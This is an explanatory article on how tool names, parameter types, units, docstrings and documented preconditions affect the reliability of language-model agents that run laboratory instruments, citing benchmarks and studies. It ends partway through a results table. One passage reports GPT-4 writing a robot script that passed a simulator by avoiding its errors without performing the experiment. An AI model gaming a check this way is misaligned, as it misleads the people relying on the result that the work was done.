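# How tool descriptions and documented preconditions affect the reliability of language-model agents in laboratory automation

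## How a language-model agent is told about laboratory tools

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, software trained to continue text, chooses actions one after another to reach a goal. In an automated laboratory, the actions might be moving a robot arm, drawing up a reagent or starting a measurement. The model only writes text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into commands. Each function that the agent can run this way is called a *tool*.

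The model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments mostly from the *tool definition*, a short written entry that gives the tool's name, a description and a list of parameters. Programmers originally wrote much of this text for other programmers, who could go and look at the machine if something was unclear. The model can check the machine only if someone has built a way for it to do so.

A liquid-handling robot moves a pipette over a deck of plates, each a grid of small wells. Its software might offer seven calls.

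| Call | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| `home()` | Drives the arm to the reference position from which it measures every later move |
| `load_plate(plate)` | Fetches a plate from storage and sets it on the deck with its lid on |
| `remove_lid()` | Lifts the lid off the plate |
| `pick_up_tip()` | Pushes the pipette into a fresh disposable tip |
| `aspirate(volume, well)` | Draws liquid from a well into the tip |
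| `dispense(volume, well)` | Pushes liquid out of the tip into a well |
| `drop_tip()` | Drops the used tip into the waste |

Moving 50 microlitres (µL) from well A1 to well B1 takes all seven calls, in nearly that order. The pipette could pick up its tip before the plate arrives, but it could not usefully aspirate until it has the tip and the plate is in place.

### From Python function to prompt

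The path to the model starts with a Python function. Its first line is the *function signature*: the name, then the parameters with their types and any default values. Underneath, a programmer can write a *docstring*, a piece of text that explains what the function does and has no effect on how it runs. Here is a vague one for `aspirate`:

```python
def aspirate(volume: float, well: str) -> float:
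    """Aspirate liquid."""
```

And here is the same function with a full one:

```python
def aspirate(volume: float, well: str) -> float:
    """Draw liquid from one well of the plate on the deck into the tip.

    Args:
        volume: Amount to draw, in microlitres (µL), from 1 to 200.
        well: Row letter, then column number, e.g. "A1".

    Call these first: home, load_plate, remove_lid, pick_up_tip.
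    Effect: moves the given volume from the well into the tip.
    Returns the total volume now in the tip, in µL.
    Raises NoTipError if the pipette carries no tip. The robot has no
    lid sensor: with the lid on, the tip will hit it and may break.
    """
```

The code below the docstring can be identical in both cases, and so can the robot's behaviour.

The docstring that Opentrons publishes for `aspirate`, a pipette function for its OT-2 liquid handler, explains the arguments in detail but only implies that the pipette needs a tip. The entry, on the *Instruments* reference page, gives the unit for the volume and explains what happens when the caller leaves the location out. It also explains behavior that nobody could guess from the signature, which is that a volume of exactly 0 fills the whole pipette on API levels below 2.16 and draws nothing from 2.16 on. But it mentions the attached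 tip only in passing, whereas the entry for `air_gap`, a related function that draws air, lists a missing tip among its errors. A person can also read Opentrons' user guide, where the sample code calls `pick_up_tip()` before `aspirate()`, but a model that receives only the docstring doesn't see that code.

Software libraries now convert such a function into a tool definition automatically. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in late 2024, is a common standard by which programs offer tools to language models. In its Python library a programmer adds a single line above the function. According to the library's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the function's name then becomes the tool's name, the docstring becomes the description, and the declared types become the *schema*, a machine-readable list of the parameters with their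 types and allowed values. The Agents SDK from OpenAI, a comparable library, works the same way and also lifts a description of each parameter out of the docstring. For the vague `aspirate` the result is roughly this:

```json
{
  "name": "aspirate",
  "description": "Aspirate liquid.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "volume": {"type": "number"},
      "well": {"type": "string"}
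    },
    "required": ["volume", "well"]
  }
}
```

Nothing here gives a unit, a format for the well or any hint that tips exist.

The definition next goes to the *harness*, the software around the model that passes it text, runs the calls it requests and returns the results. Under MCP the harness collects the definitions by sending the robot's software a `tools/list` request. After that they are prompt text like any other. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company's interface puts them into the system message, the standing text ahead of the user's request, where they take up part of the model's limited context and count towards the bill. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes much the same arrangement for Claude: the interface assembles a special system prompt from the definitions and the developer's own instructions. Then the loop begins:

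1. The harness sends the model the user's request together with the tool definitions.
2. The model replies with a structured call, for instance `{"name": "aspirate", "arguments": {"volume": 50, "well": "A1"}}`.
3. The harness reads the call and runs the function.
4. The harness sends the return value, or an error message, back to the model along with everything that came before.
5. The model makes another call or writes its final answer.

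The MCP library can catch some mistakes before they reach the robot. If the programmer declares in the schema, and not just in the docstring, that `volume` must be between 1 and 200, the library rejects a request for 500 before the function runs and returns the reason, so the model can try again with a smaller number. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), distinguishes these correctable errors from malformed requests, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. The check covers only the arguments, so a request for 50 µL from A1 passes whether or not the pipette has a tip.

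A tool description can help a model interpret the tool's output. *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (Kitchin, 2025) introduced Claude-Light, a teaching instrument made of a coloured lamp and a light sensor. Kitchin gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the docstring of one instrument function as the tool description and asked for the intensity at 515 nanometres with the green channel at 0.5. The model requested the call, and the program ran it and returned three unlabelled numbers: 1814, 32338 and 787. The model correctly reported the second, using a result whose wavelength order is given only in the function's documentation.

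It is harder to tell from accounts like this how much descriptions matter in general. Anthropic, a vendor, advises developers to write "extremely detailed descriptions" but gives no measurement to support the advice. Pak, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani (2025), in *Agentic Additive Manufacturing Alloy Evaluation*, connected Claude Sonnet 4 to alloy-simulation software and found that a bare one-line registration makes a tool callable, but that declared types and docstrings significantly improve the model's use of it. They report this from experience, not from a controlled test. OpenAI's rule of thumb, the "intern test", is whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model receives, and the words "Aspirate liquid" alone would not be enough.

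### What the model does not see

The model receives the function's definition but not its code, which stays on the laboratory's computer. If `aspirate` silently rounds volumes, or homes the arm first when somebody has forgotten to, the model can learn this only from the description or the results, unless it can open the source files. When documentation is missing altogether, models tend to invent something plausible. Kitchin asked for a script that used the Claude-Light library, which was newer than the model's training data, and the model returned calls to `set_green()` and `measure_output()`, functions it had made up. A later prompt that named the right class and included two lines of sample usage produced working code.

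There are usually more layers between the function and the motor. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026), which deals with electron microscopes, points out that most manufacturers' programming interfaces load only inside the manufacturer's own control program, so a tool has to pass its request to another process. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes a reactor for growing thin films in which a Python interface communicates over a network connection with a separate program that operates the hardware. A fault in one of these layers reaches the model, if at all, as a line of error text.

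The definition of `aspirate` is the same whether the deck is full or empty, so it does not describe the current state of the laboratory. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the list of tools change over time, but not as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection. This appears to rule out keeping `aspirate` off a robot's list until the agent has called `pick_up_tip`. MCP also keeps no session. It recommends returning an explicit label when software needs to connect one call with the next, which the model then copies into later calls. For example, `load_plate` might return a plate number that `aspirate` then requires. Unlike the label, the tip on the pipette is a physical object, and it will still be there when a new conversation starts with no record of it.

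Laboratories work around this by adding tools that read the state. In *UniLabOS* (2025), an operating system for automated laboratories, an agent queries the live contents of the deck before it plans a liquid transfer. How information is made available to the model also seems to matter. MCP has "resources", data that a model can look up without calling a tool. Pak and colleagues found that their model used these unreliably, while tools with the same function gave consistently reliable responses.

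### Why a pipette is harder than a web search

Laboratory calls act on a shared physical state, so whether one succeeds depends on what earlier calls did. Web searches don't change what they search, so an agent can follow a poor query with another, and the order hardly matters. *BioMARS* (2025), which describes a robotic system for biological experiments, lists faults for an inspecting component to catch. Many are skipped steps: no tip on the pipette when liquid removal starts, a dish lid still closed at aspiration, no rotor in the centrifuge when the tubes go in. Each of these is an unmet *precondition*, a condition that must hold before a call can work or be made safely.

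Models can also request several calls in a single reply, and some harnesses run them at the same time. This saves a little time when the calls are independent, as with two searches, but if `pick_up_tip` and `aspirate` run together, aspiration may start before the tip is attached. *EAA* (2026), which describes an agent system for materials characterization, favours controlled, deterministic execution over concurrency to make experiments more robust. OpenAI lets developers switch parallel calls off.

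Instruments are also slow. An incubation can run for eight hours, and an agent that waits for the function to return can do nothing else in the meantime. Dos Reis and Dravid split each long-running image analysis into four tools, which start the job, report its status, fetch its result and stop it. This frees the agent to do other work while the analysis runs, but it now has to call several tools in the right order, and the tool descriptions have to explain that order.

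Merging functions solves only part of the problem. OpenAI advises developers to merge functions that always run in sequence, and a programmer could combine the four pipette calls into a single `transfer`. But whether to keep a tip or change it between wells is a scientific decision, since a used tip carries traces of the last sample. Opentrons' own combined functions leave this decision to the caller, who sets a parameter to choose one tip for the whole command, a new tip each time, or no tip handling.

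Errors are also expensive. Yanguas-Gil cites the cost and duration of experiments and the risk of damaging valuable equipment, and adds that in semiconductor processing, contamination can pass through several later steps before anyone detects it. A language model samples its output, so the same request can produce a different tool call the next time, and one successful run is only weak evidence that the next will succeed.

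A call can also be well formed but physically absurd. Dos Reis and Dravid give the examples of a microscope stage tilt of 95° and a negative exposure time. Their server rejects any tilt beyond 80° in either direction. They call this bounded execution rather than safety because the bounds do not replace hardware interlocks or an operator's approval. They tested the design on a simulator, not on a microscope.

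### Early systems

Chemists and biologists connected GPT-4 to liquid handlers within weeks of its release in March 2023 and immediately ran into gaps in its knowledge of the equipment. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described the agent that became known as Coscientist. Its planner, GPT-4, could issue four commands: search the web, run Python, look up documentation and run an experiment. GPT-4's training data stopped in September 2021, before Opentrons released a heater-shaker module that the planned chemistry needed.

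Boiko and colleagues put the "Getting Started" page of the OT-2's documentation into the system prompt and indexed all 14 sections of the documentation with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. For each query from the planner, the software returned the closest sections, up to a total of 7,800 tokens (word fragments). In the main demonstration, a pair of carbon–carbon coupling reactions, GPT-4 wrote a script with the wrong name for the heater-shaker, consulted the documentation and corrected the name. The corrected protocol ran, and chemical analysis found the target products of both reactions. Boiko and colleagues call the lookup critical for this task, but they report no run without it, so how much it contributed is unknown.

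In *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation* (2023), Inagaki, Kato and colleagues relied on error messages instead. They had GPT-4 write complete OT-2 scripts for replacing the liquid in a cell culture, ran each script in Opentrons' simulator and fed any error back to the model, for up to five attempts. With step-by-step instructions, 13 of 22 sessions succeeded on the first attempt and 21 within five. With only the goal, 3 of 17 succeeded on the first attempt and 12 within five. The older GPT-3.5 never succeeded on the first attempt, but within five it succeeded in 5 of 10 sessions with step-by-step instructions and 2 of 12 with only the goal.

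The team counted a script as successful whenever the simulator raised no error. For a longer protocol, GPT-4 wrote a script that passed by avoiding the errors but did not carry out the experiment. A simulator also contains no liquid, and in the current Opentrons library, the function that checks a well for liquid always returns True in simulation.

Newer systems still use a simulator but also check the real machine. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that configures and runs its own laboratory set-up, and in November 2026 they reported a quantum-dot synthesis on an OT-2. The agent first used read-only calls to check the deck layout, the pipettes and the supply of tips. It then wrote a protocol, ran it in a simulator that matched the robot's software version, and froze the file so that the robot's gateway would reject any later change. The system sent the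 236 commands one at a time, recording the device's state before each and confirming afterwards that nothing was still moving.

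## Function names, parameters, types and units

A good function signature can prevent many wrong calls before anyone writes a sentence of description. Suppose the liquid handler offered `aspirate` in this form, with a third parameter for the kind of liquid, because thick liquids need slower drawing:

```python
def aspirate(v, w, c):
```

An agent that has to draw 50 µL of glycerol from well A1 might request `aspirate(0.05, "1A", 3)`. It has guessed that the volume is in millilitres, that the column comes before the row in the well name, and that 3 is the code for a thick liquid. Any of these guesses could be wrong, and the agent can't check them from the function's signature.

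### Names and the choice of tool

The name mainly affects which tool the model picks. Many laboratories also own a plate washer, which aspirates liquid from the wells into the waste. If the washer and the pipetting robot both offer an `aspirate` tool, calling the washer's by mistake destroys the sample. Names like `pipette_aspirate` and `washer_aspirate` make the difference clear. An unofficial guide, modelcontextprotocol.info's *Writing Effective MCP Tools*, recommends this pattern (`tickets_search`, not `search`) because tool names have to be unique only within one server, and a harness may combine tools from several servers.

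Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) reports that the position of a shared label in tool names had "non-trivial effects" in the company's own evaluations, so `pipette_aspirate` and `aspirate_pipette` could give different results. The effects varied by model, and the article gives no figures. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) names wrong tool selection and incorrect parameters as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Letting the model search for tools, instead of giving it every definition at the start, raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The search matches names and descriptions, so a vague name can keep the model from finding a tool. Anthropic was testing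 its own models and product, and it gives no sample sizes with the figures.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, studied the choice between similar tools more systematically. They gave eight models a set of 12 working tools for weather, mathematics, files, search and databases, mixed with "canaries", altered copies each with one specific flaw. The models worked through 120 tasks under three conditions, for a total of 8,640 runs. For each type of canary, the table gives the share of tasks including that type in which a model called it at least once.

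| Flaw in the canary | Six larger models (mean) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description promises more power than the task needs | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Needs a login that the description leaves out | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Works for one fixed case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Returns old stored data, as its description admits | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Carries an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
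| Requires a key that the agent does not have | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

Inflated claims were the only flaw that often misled the larger models. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units` although `convert_units` would have been enough. Such claims misled it in 57.9% of tasks. When Anand and Chattaraj toned down the descriptions, for example from "solves the hardest cases with research-grade accuracy" to "optimized variant with extended precision", the rate fell only to 49.2%. They did not change the tool names, so the word "advanced" may explain some of the remaining errors. Agents would probably make the same mistake in a laboratory that offers `precision_aspirate` alongside `aspirate`.

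On average, 1.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls in a task went to canaries, compared with 17.8% for GPT-5.2, 31.1% for GPT-4.1 and 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Many models switched to a working tool after the mistake, and those runs succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 16% for runs that never switched. Switching helps less in a laboratory, where the mistaken call may already have caused a washer to empty the plate.

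Some of the canaries are debatable. Opus 4.8 lost a point for using `get_forecast_mumbai` to get a forecast for Mumbai, which seems a reasonable choice. The login canaries test something closer to guesswork, because their descriptions don't mention that a login is required, and the only clue is a name like `private_read_file`. The tools returned synthetic data, and none ran an instrument.

### Parameter names and types

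Parameter names help the model build a call that the software can accept. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced the parameter names with `p1`, `p2` and so on in a test of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the tool's name already in place, all three models matched the schema less often after the change. Names such as `v`, `w` and `c` are hardly better than `p1`, `p2` and `p3`, although the test used only small models and 30 pairs of tools.

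*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes a way to find good names using the model itself. The method gives the model a description of a tool or parameter, has it propose many names, and keeps the one most similar to the others, on the assumption that this is the name most familiar from the model's training. A good name is also unambiguous. Anthropic recommends `user_id` over `user` because a "user" could be a name or a number, and `source_well` is better than `well` for the same reason.

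The values a tool uses matter as well as their labels. Anthropic found that Claude retrieved items more precisely and invented fewer identifiers when its tools replaced long random codes with readable names, or even with integers counting up from 0. A tool could therefore show the agent `plate_2` while the database keeps the plate's barcode.

Type checks reject values of the wrong type. If `volume` must be a number, the text "50 µL" is rejected, and if `source_well` must be text, so is the number 1. A schema can also set more detailed rules. Dos Reis and Dravid require a region of interest in a microscope image to be four numbers, in order and within the image, and their server rejects any field it does not recognise. But `aspirate(0.05, "1A", 3)` passes a check for a number, text and a number, and every argument may still be wrong.

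### Units and ranges

A unit error is hard to spot because the call remains valid. In *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026), physics graduate students and other domain experts reviewed every problem that GPT-5.2 had answered incorrectly. Of these incorrect answers, 35.7% were off by a factor of more than 100, which the paper attributes to mishandled units or exponents. The problems were scientific calculations, not instrument calls.

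A unit is especially easy to miss when it is not written next to the value. Scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms, set the unit system on a separate line. With `units metal`, velocities are in ångströms per picosecond. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) found that models frequently wrote a projectile velocity of 2000, apparently in metres per second. That speed is 20 ångströms per picosecond, so the projectile flew 100 times too fast.

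Such errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), which catalogues failures in simulations built with language models, reports that GPT set a gas inlet velocity to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and that the error surfaced thirteen prompts later. In another run, Claude used a molar mass for carbon of 12 kilograms per mole instead of 0.012, which made the reaction calculation wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

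The remedy for `aspirate` is to rename `volume` to `volume_ul` and declare a range from 1 to 200. The name puts the unit into every call the model writes. The range gives the model a sense of scale, and here the library's range check also catches every confusion with millilitres, because any volume the tip can hold is at most 0.2 in millilitres, which is below the minimum of 1. The check would not catch a request for 5 µL in place of 50, and a range wide enough for normal use might well have allowed the inlet velocity of 14.6. Ranges also fail where two units share plausible values. An incubation of 30 could be 30 seconds or 30 minutes, so the parameter name has to state the unit, as in `duration_min`.

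Only one component should be responsible for converting values. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) had a model read values from published graphs, one of which plotted the square of the wanted quantity. When the model and the software shared responsibility for the conversion, sometimes both took the square root and sometimes neither did, and the results were off by about eight orders of magnitude. The repository's developers then required the model to return the values as plotted and declare which quantity they represented, and had the software convert them once. The error on that graph fell to about 10%. Since the model may still convert values before returning them, the software also checks that their size is plausible for the declared quantity. A pipette tool could similarly accept a volume with its unit and convert it to microlitres in code.

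### Allowed values, defaults and examples

A model can only guess that the number 3 stands for a thick liquid. If the schema instead lists the allowed values "aqueous", "viscous" and "volatile", the model can choose one by its meaning. The list also fixes the exact spelling, including capitalization, which models can get wrong. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on office tasks such as querying a database of orders. On one difficult query, a large Qwen3 model sometimes searched for "Active" although the task used "active".

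This error became more common in a guided version of the query, in which Roig told the model to inspect the database's structure first, gave a column a clearer name and mentioned that zero could be a valid answer. The model's success rate fell from 71.7% to 56.2% in one set of runs and from 67.9% to 58.8% in another. On a simpler query, however, the clearer column name and the advice to inspect the structure had raised the average score across all models from 19.56 to 29.25 out of 30. Roig changed the name and the instructions together, so the results do not show how much the name contributed to either outcome. A list of allowed values would have dealt with the capital letter directly.

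A default value prevents errors from missing arguments, but it can let an agent skip a choice it needed to make. With "aqueous" as the default, an agent that doesn't account for the glycerol gets no error, and the pipette probably draws too little. Making the argument compulsory doesn't guarantee a correct value, because models may supply a generic one. In the LAMMPS study, models often set the spacing of atoms in a crystal to 1 ångström when the script needed a value for the particular material. A default is safest where a wrong choice does little harm. A laboratory that handles many thick liquids would do better with no default, so that the list of values prompts the model to choose.

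Some conventions don't fit into a schema. In Anthropic's example, the schema for a tool that creates support tickets declares the due date as text without specifying its format, and allows an escalation field without indicating which tickets need one. Adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on "complex parameter handling" from 72% to 90% in the company's internal tests. Anthropic does not report how much each kind of clarification contributed to this gain. It recommends one to five realistic samples per tool and expects less benefit for tools with a single obvious parameter.

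With all these changes, the signature becomes:

```python
def pipette_aspirate(
    volume_ul: Annotated[float, Field(ge=1, le=200)],
    source_well: Annotated[str, Field(pattern="^[A-H]([1-9]|1[0-2])$")],
    liquid_class: Literal["aqueous", "viscous", "volatile"] = "aqueous",
) -> float:
```

The pattern accepts A1 to H12, the wells of a standard 96-well plate, and rejects "1A". Two sample calls can go with it, one that relies on the default and one that doesn't:

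```json
"input_examples": [
  {"volume_ul": 50, "source_well": "A1"},
  {"volume_ul": 50, "source_well": "A1", "liquid_class": "viscous"}
]
```

### What the tool sends back

A tool's messages also affect what the model does next. In Roig's benchmark, the Python tool returned "Code executed successfully with no output" whenever a script printed nothing. One task was to find the words at two given positions in a text file and save them to another file, so a correct script didn't need to print anything. The best model overall, Qwen3-235B-A22B Instruct, sometimes took "no output" to mean failure. It ran the script again or decided that the Python tool was broken, and then tried to count the words without code, which never worked.

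The model used Python in 59% of its attempts at this task and was almost always right when it did, but it succeeded in only 57.9% of attempts overall. The smaller Llama 4 Scout used Python in 84% of its attempts and succeeded in 80.0%. Roig examined failed runs and traced the problem to the message, but did not test a different wording, so the benefit of a better message is unknown. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) includes a transcript with the same pattern, in which a model reruns its code because the first run produced no output.

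Repeating a call to `pipette_aspirate` draws another 50 µL, unlike repeating a word count, which is harmless. The function returns the total volume, which helps the model avoid this mistake by showing that the first call worked. Anthropic recommends that error messages explain how to correct the call, perhaps with an example of valid input, and not just return a code. For a volume of 0.05, a useful message would be "volume_ul must be between 1 and 200 microlitres. Did you mean 50?"

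### The atomic layer deposition benchmark

A better signature can help a model express an action correctly, but it doesn't necessarily help the model choose the right one. A benchmark on a thin-film reactor at Argonne National Laboratory gives some idea of how much expressing and choosing actions each matter. The reactor uses atomic layer deposition, which grows a film by exposing a surface to two chemicals in turn, a precursor and a co-reactant, and purging the chamber between them. The reaction in each exposure stops by itself once the surface is saturated, and the cycle repeats until the film is thick enough.

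In *Design and performance of AI agents interfacing with an atomic layer deposition tool*, Yanguas-Gil, Jones, Kim and colleagues (2026) connected a simple agent to this reactor and compared different models in it. Yanguas-Gil summarised the results in the August 2026 review. For each challenge, software generated a description of the reactor from its configuration and added it to the prompt, sometimes with a list of earlier experiments. The model had to answer with a single call in JSON, a structured text format, that chose the channels for the two chemicals and the number of cycles. Harder challenges required combining two processes to make a doped material, or treating a surface with only one precursor.

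Some challenges were direct instructions, such as "Grow ten cycles of TMA/water", where TMA is trimethylaluminium. Others named only the product, as in "Grow ten cycles of alumina", and the model had to infer that TMA and water would produce it. The benchmark contained 30 challenges of the second kind, and each model attempted them in five independent runs. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the model's call matched the correct one.

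| Model | Direct instruction | Working out the process |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| **Mean** | **0.96** | **0.82** |

Six of the nine models followed direct instructions perfectly. They could read the configuration, find the right channels and write a valid call, so a clearer interface could not have raised their scores on those challenges. The same models scored 0.04 to 0.28 lower when they also had to choose the chemistry. They did worse on processes that are rare in the literature and on counter-intuitive ones, such as growing a pure metal with a co-reactant that normally oxidises, and renaming a parameter would not fix those errors. GPT-3.5 widens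 the average gap, but without it the means are still 0.98 for direct instructions and 0.87 when the models also choose the chemistry. No model in the table is newer than 2025, so current ones may do better.

The two kinds of error are not completely separate. If a laboratory wrote its known recipes into the tool definition, a model could read some of the chemistry there instead of supplying it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored nearly the same on both kinds of challenge, so most of its errors may have come from building the call. The benchmark also tested only some of the possible errors in a call. Channel numbers and cycle counts have no units, so a perfect score on direct instructions does not show that a model would get a volume or an exposure time right.

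In a companion study by Yanguas-Gil, *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026), an agent ran experiments on a simulated reactor to find the shortest exposure times that still gave full growth. The prompt listed the four times in a process, one exposure and one purge for each chemical, and described the purge times as already optimal. In ten runs from the same starting point, the agent almost always reported success and came close to full growth, but it settled on noticeably different exposure times. The prompt had defined the parameters clearly, and the variation came from how the model searched.

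The single-call benchmark needs no reactor because scoring only requires comparing the model's call with the correct one. Yanguas-Gil suggests using such tests to improve an interface before connecting it to real equipment. A laboratory could give the same requests to an agent with `aspirate(v, w, c)` and to one with `pipette_aspirate`, and count each one's wrong calls.

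## The descriptive text: common gaps and the effect of filling them

The signature of `pipette_aspirate` gives the unit, the range and the format of the well name. The description has to cover when to use the tool, what the robot fails to detect and what the returned number means, because the signature can't convey these. In 2023, developers mostly taught models about tools with demonstrations in the prompt rather than descriptions. Each demonstration was a sample request followed by the correct calls.

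*Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (Hsieh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether written documentation could replace demonstrations of tool use. It used three existing benchmarks, which covered science questions, arithmetic with tables and reasoning about pairs of images. On all three, GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well with documentation alone as when it also had a dozen or so demonstrations. On the image benchmark, it scored 63.4 with documentation alone and 0 with neither documentation nor demonstrations.

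The team also built a harder test from 200 Google Cloud commands, which they renamed so that the model could not have seen them in training. Each of the 50 questions needed at least two commands. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing commands. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.13 with no help, 0.19 with the best set of demonstrations and 0.45 with documentation. Adding demonstrations to the documentation did not improve on this, with scores of 0.42 to 0.44. In one example, the model that had only demonstrations wrote a port setting as `-P`, as in a familiar Linux command, although the tool required `--port`. With the documentation, it used the right flag and also created a topic before sending messages to it, a necessary step the question did not mention.

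When Hsieh and colleagues cut the documents to different lengths, scores rose up to about 600 words and then fell. They attribute the fall to the trouble that models of the time had with long texts. An F1 of 0.45 is far from reliable, and both models tested are long obsolete. But the documentation came from Google's long, detailed manuals, and most tool descriptions today are much shorter.

### Six components and a five-point scale

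The fullest account of what tool descriptions leave out is *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Programmers call a sign of poor design a "smell", and the paper uses the word for a defect in a description. The team collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Companies and other official organisations, including GitHub and PayPal, maintain 23 of the servers, and the open-source community maintains the rest.

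To decide what a good description contains, the team read Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, mainly tutorials, blog posts and online discussions. They summarized the advice as six components. The table applies each component to `aspirate` and gives the share of the 856 tools that fell short on it.

| Component | What it covers | In a description of `aspirate` | Defective tools |
|---|---|---|---|
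| Purpose | What the tool does and returns | Draws liquid into the tip and returns the total volume in it | 56.0% |
| Guidelines | When to use the tool and when not to | Use it for transfers; use the washer to empty a plate | 89.3% |
| Limitations | What the tool cannot do | Cannot detect a lid | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | What each input means and changes | `volume` is in µL, from 1 to 200 | 84.3% |
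| Examples | Sample uses that support the prose | `aspirate(50, "A1")` | 77.9% |
| Length and completeness | Enough sentences to cover the rest | Four or more for full marks | 79.1% |

Each component receives a score from 1 to 5. For purpose, a 5 means the text clearly explains the function, its behaviour and the data it returns. A 3 means it gives a basic explanation without those details, and a 1 means the purpose is unclear or missing. A jury of three language models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B) scores every description separately, and a mean below 3 counts as a defect. The Airbnb search tool, for instance, received 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, a mean of about 2.7, which counts as a defect. Their scores agreed well on most components but only moderately on examples.

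By this measure, 97.1% of the 856 tools had at least one defect. The official servers did not do better than the community ones by a statistically significant margin. The description of PayPal's tool for creating invoices, "Creates PayPal Invoice Link", is about as informative as "Aspirate liquid".

The 97.1% partly reflects how strict the scale is. A tool has to pass on all six components, and a description of one short sentence normally fails on length even if the tool needs no more. The scale also gives parameters the lowest score when only the schema explains them, so the signature of `pipette_aspirate` would fail on parameters even though its schema gives the unit and range. The item on examples gives full marks to a description that is clear without them, which may be why the jurors agreed least on it.

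In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to compare descriptions with the code behind them on 10,831 MCP servers. They counted 1,285 cases of a parameter without a description and 773 of an unmentioned side effect. These rates are much lower than in the smaller study because the two studies defined gaps differently. Wang, Li and colleagues also found 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning. The jury of Hasan and colleagues scored descriptions without checking them against the code, so a detailed but false description could have received full marks.

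For a laboratory, the largest gap is in the scale, because none of its six components requires a description to state what must happen before a call. A juror might count a line such as "Call these first" under guidelines or limitations, but a description could score 5 on all six without it.

### What a missing detail can do

Hasan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a financial assistant that fetches share prices from Yahoo Finance. The tool, `get_historical_stock_prices`, accepts a general period such as a month or a year. Its description adds "Either use period parameter or use start and end", but it never names the two date parameters properly or gives a date format. When users asked about a particular month, the model could not tell how to request it, so it used the period parameter and downloaded several years of prices. This made the answers slower and more expensive.

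When another version of the server named the parameters `start_date` and `end_date` and gave the format as yyyy-mm-dd, the model requested only the dates it needed. The paper presents this as a scenario about a fictional engineer and gives no measurements, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often.

Every call to the first version returned valid data without an error. A plate reader with the same flaw might scan the whole spectrum of all 96 wells when the user wanted one wavelength in one column. The agent would still find the right number in the output, and people might not notice the wasted instrument time or the extra light on a light-sensitive sample.

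### Rewriting the descriptions

To test whether better text improves results, Hasan and colleagues rewrote the tool descriptions in an existing benchmark. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a first draft from each original description and its schema. The researchers then ran each tool by hand through Claude Desktop, with at least one request that should work and one that should fail, and saved the results. They found, for example, that the share-price tool returns nothing when the start and end dates are the same. GPT-4.1 mini used these records to write the limitations and examples. On the original scale, the median score for every component rose from between 1 and 2 to almost 5.

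*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 231 tasks written for agents connected to real services such as Google Maps, GitHub and Yahoo Finance. It excludes tasks that models could solve consistently within five tries. Programs check the outcome, usually with several checks per task, and a task counts as solved only if it passes all of them. GPT-5, the best model tested, solved only 43.72% of the tasks.

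The table gives the results for the four models that Hasan and colleagues tested, with the original text first and the rewritten text second. The last column gives the number of steps per solved task, calculated by dividing the average number of steps by the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean share of checks passed | Steps per task | Steps per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
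| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 0.41 → 0.47 | 5.24 → 8.08 | 29 → 27 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% → 26.0% | 0.38 → 0.43 | 7.78 → 14.06 | 39 → 54 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 0.41 → 0.45 | 7.33 → 14.79 | 30 → 59 |
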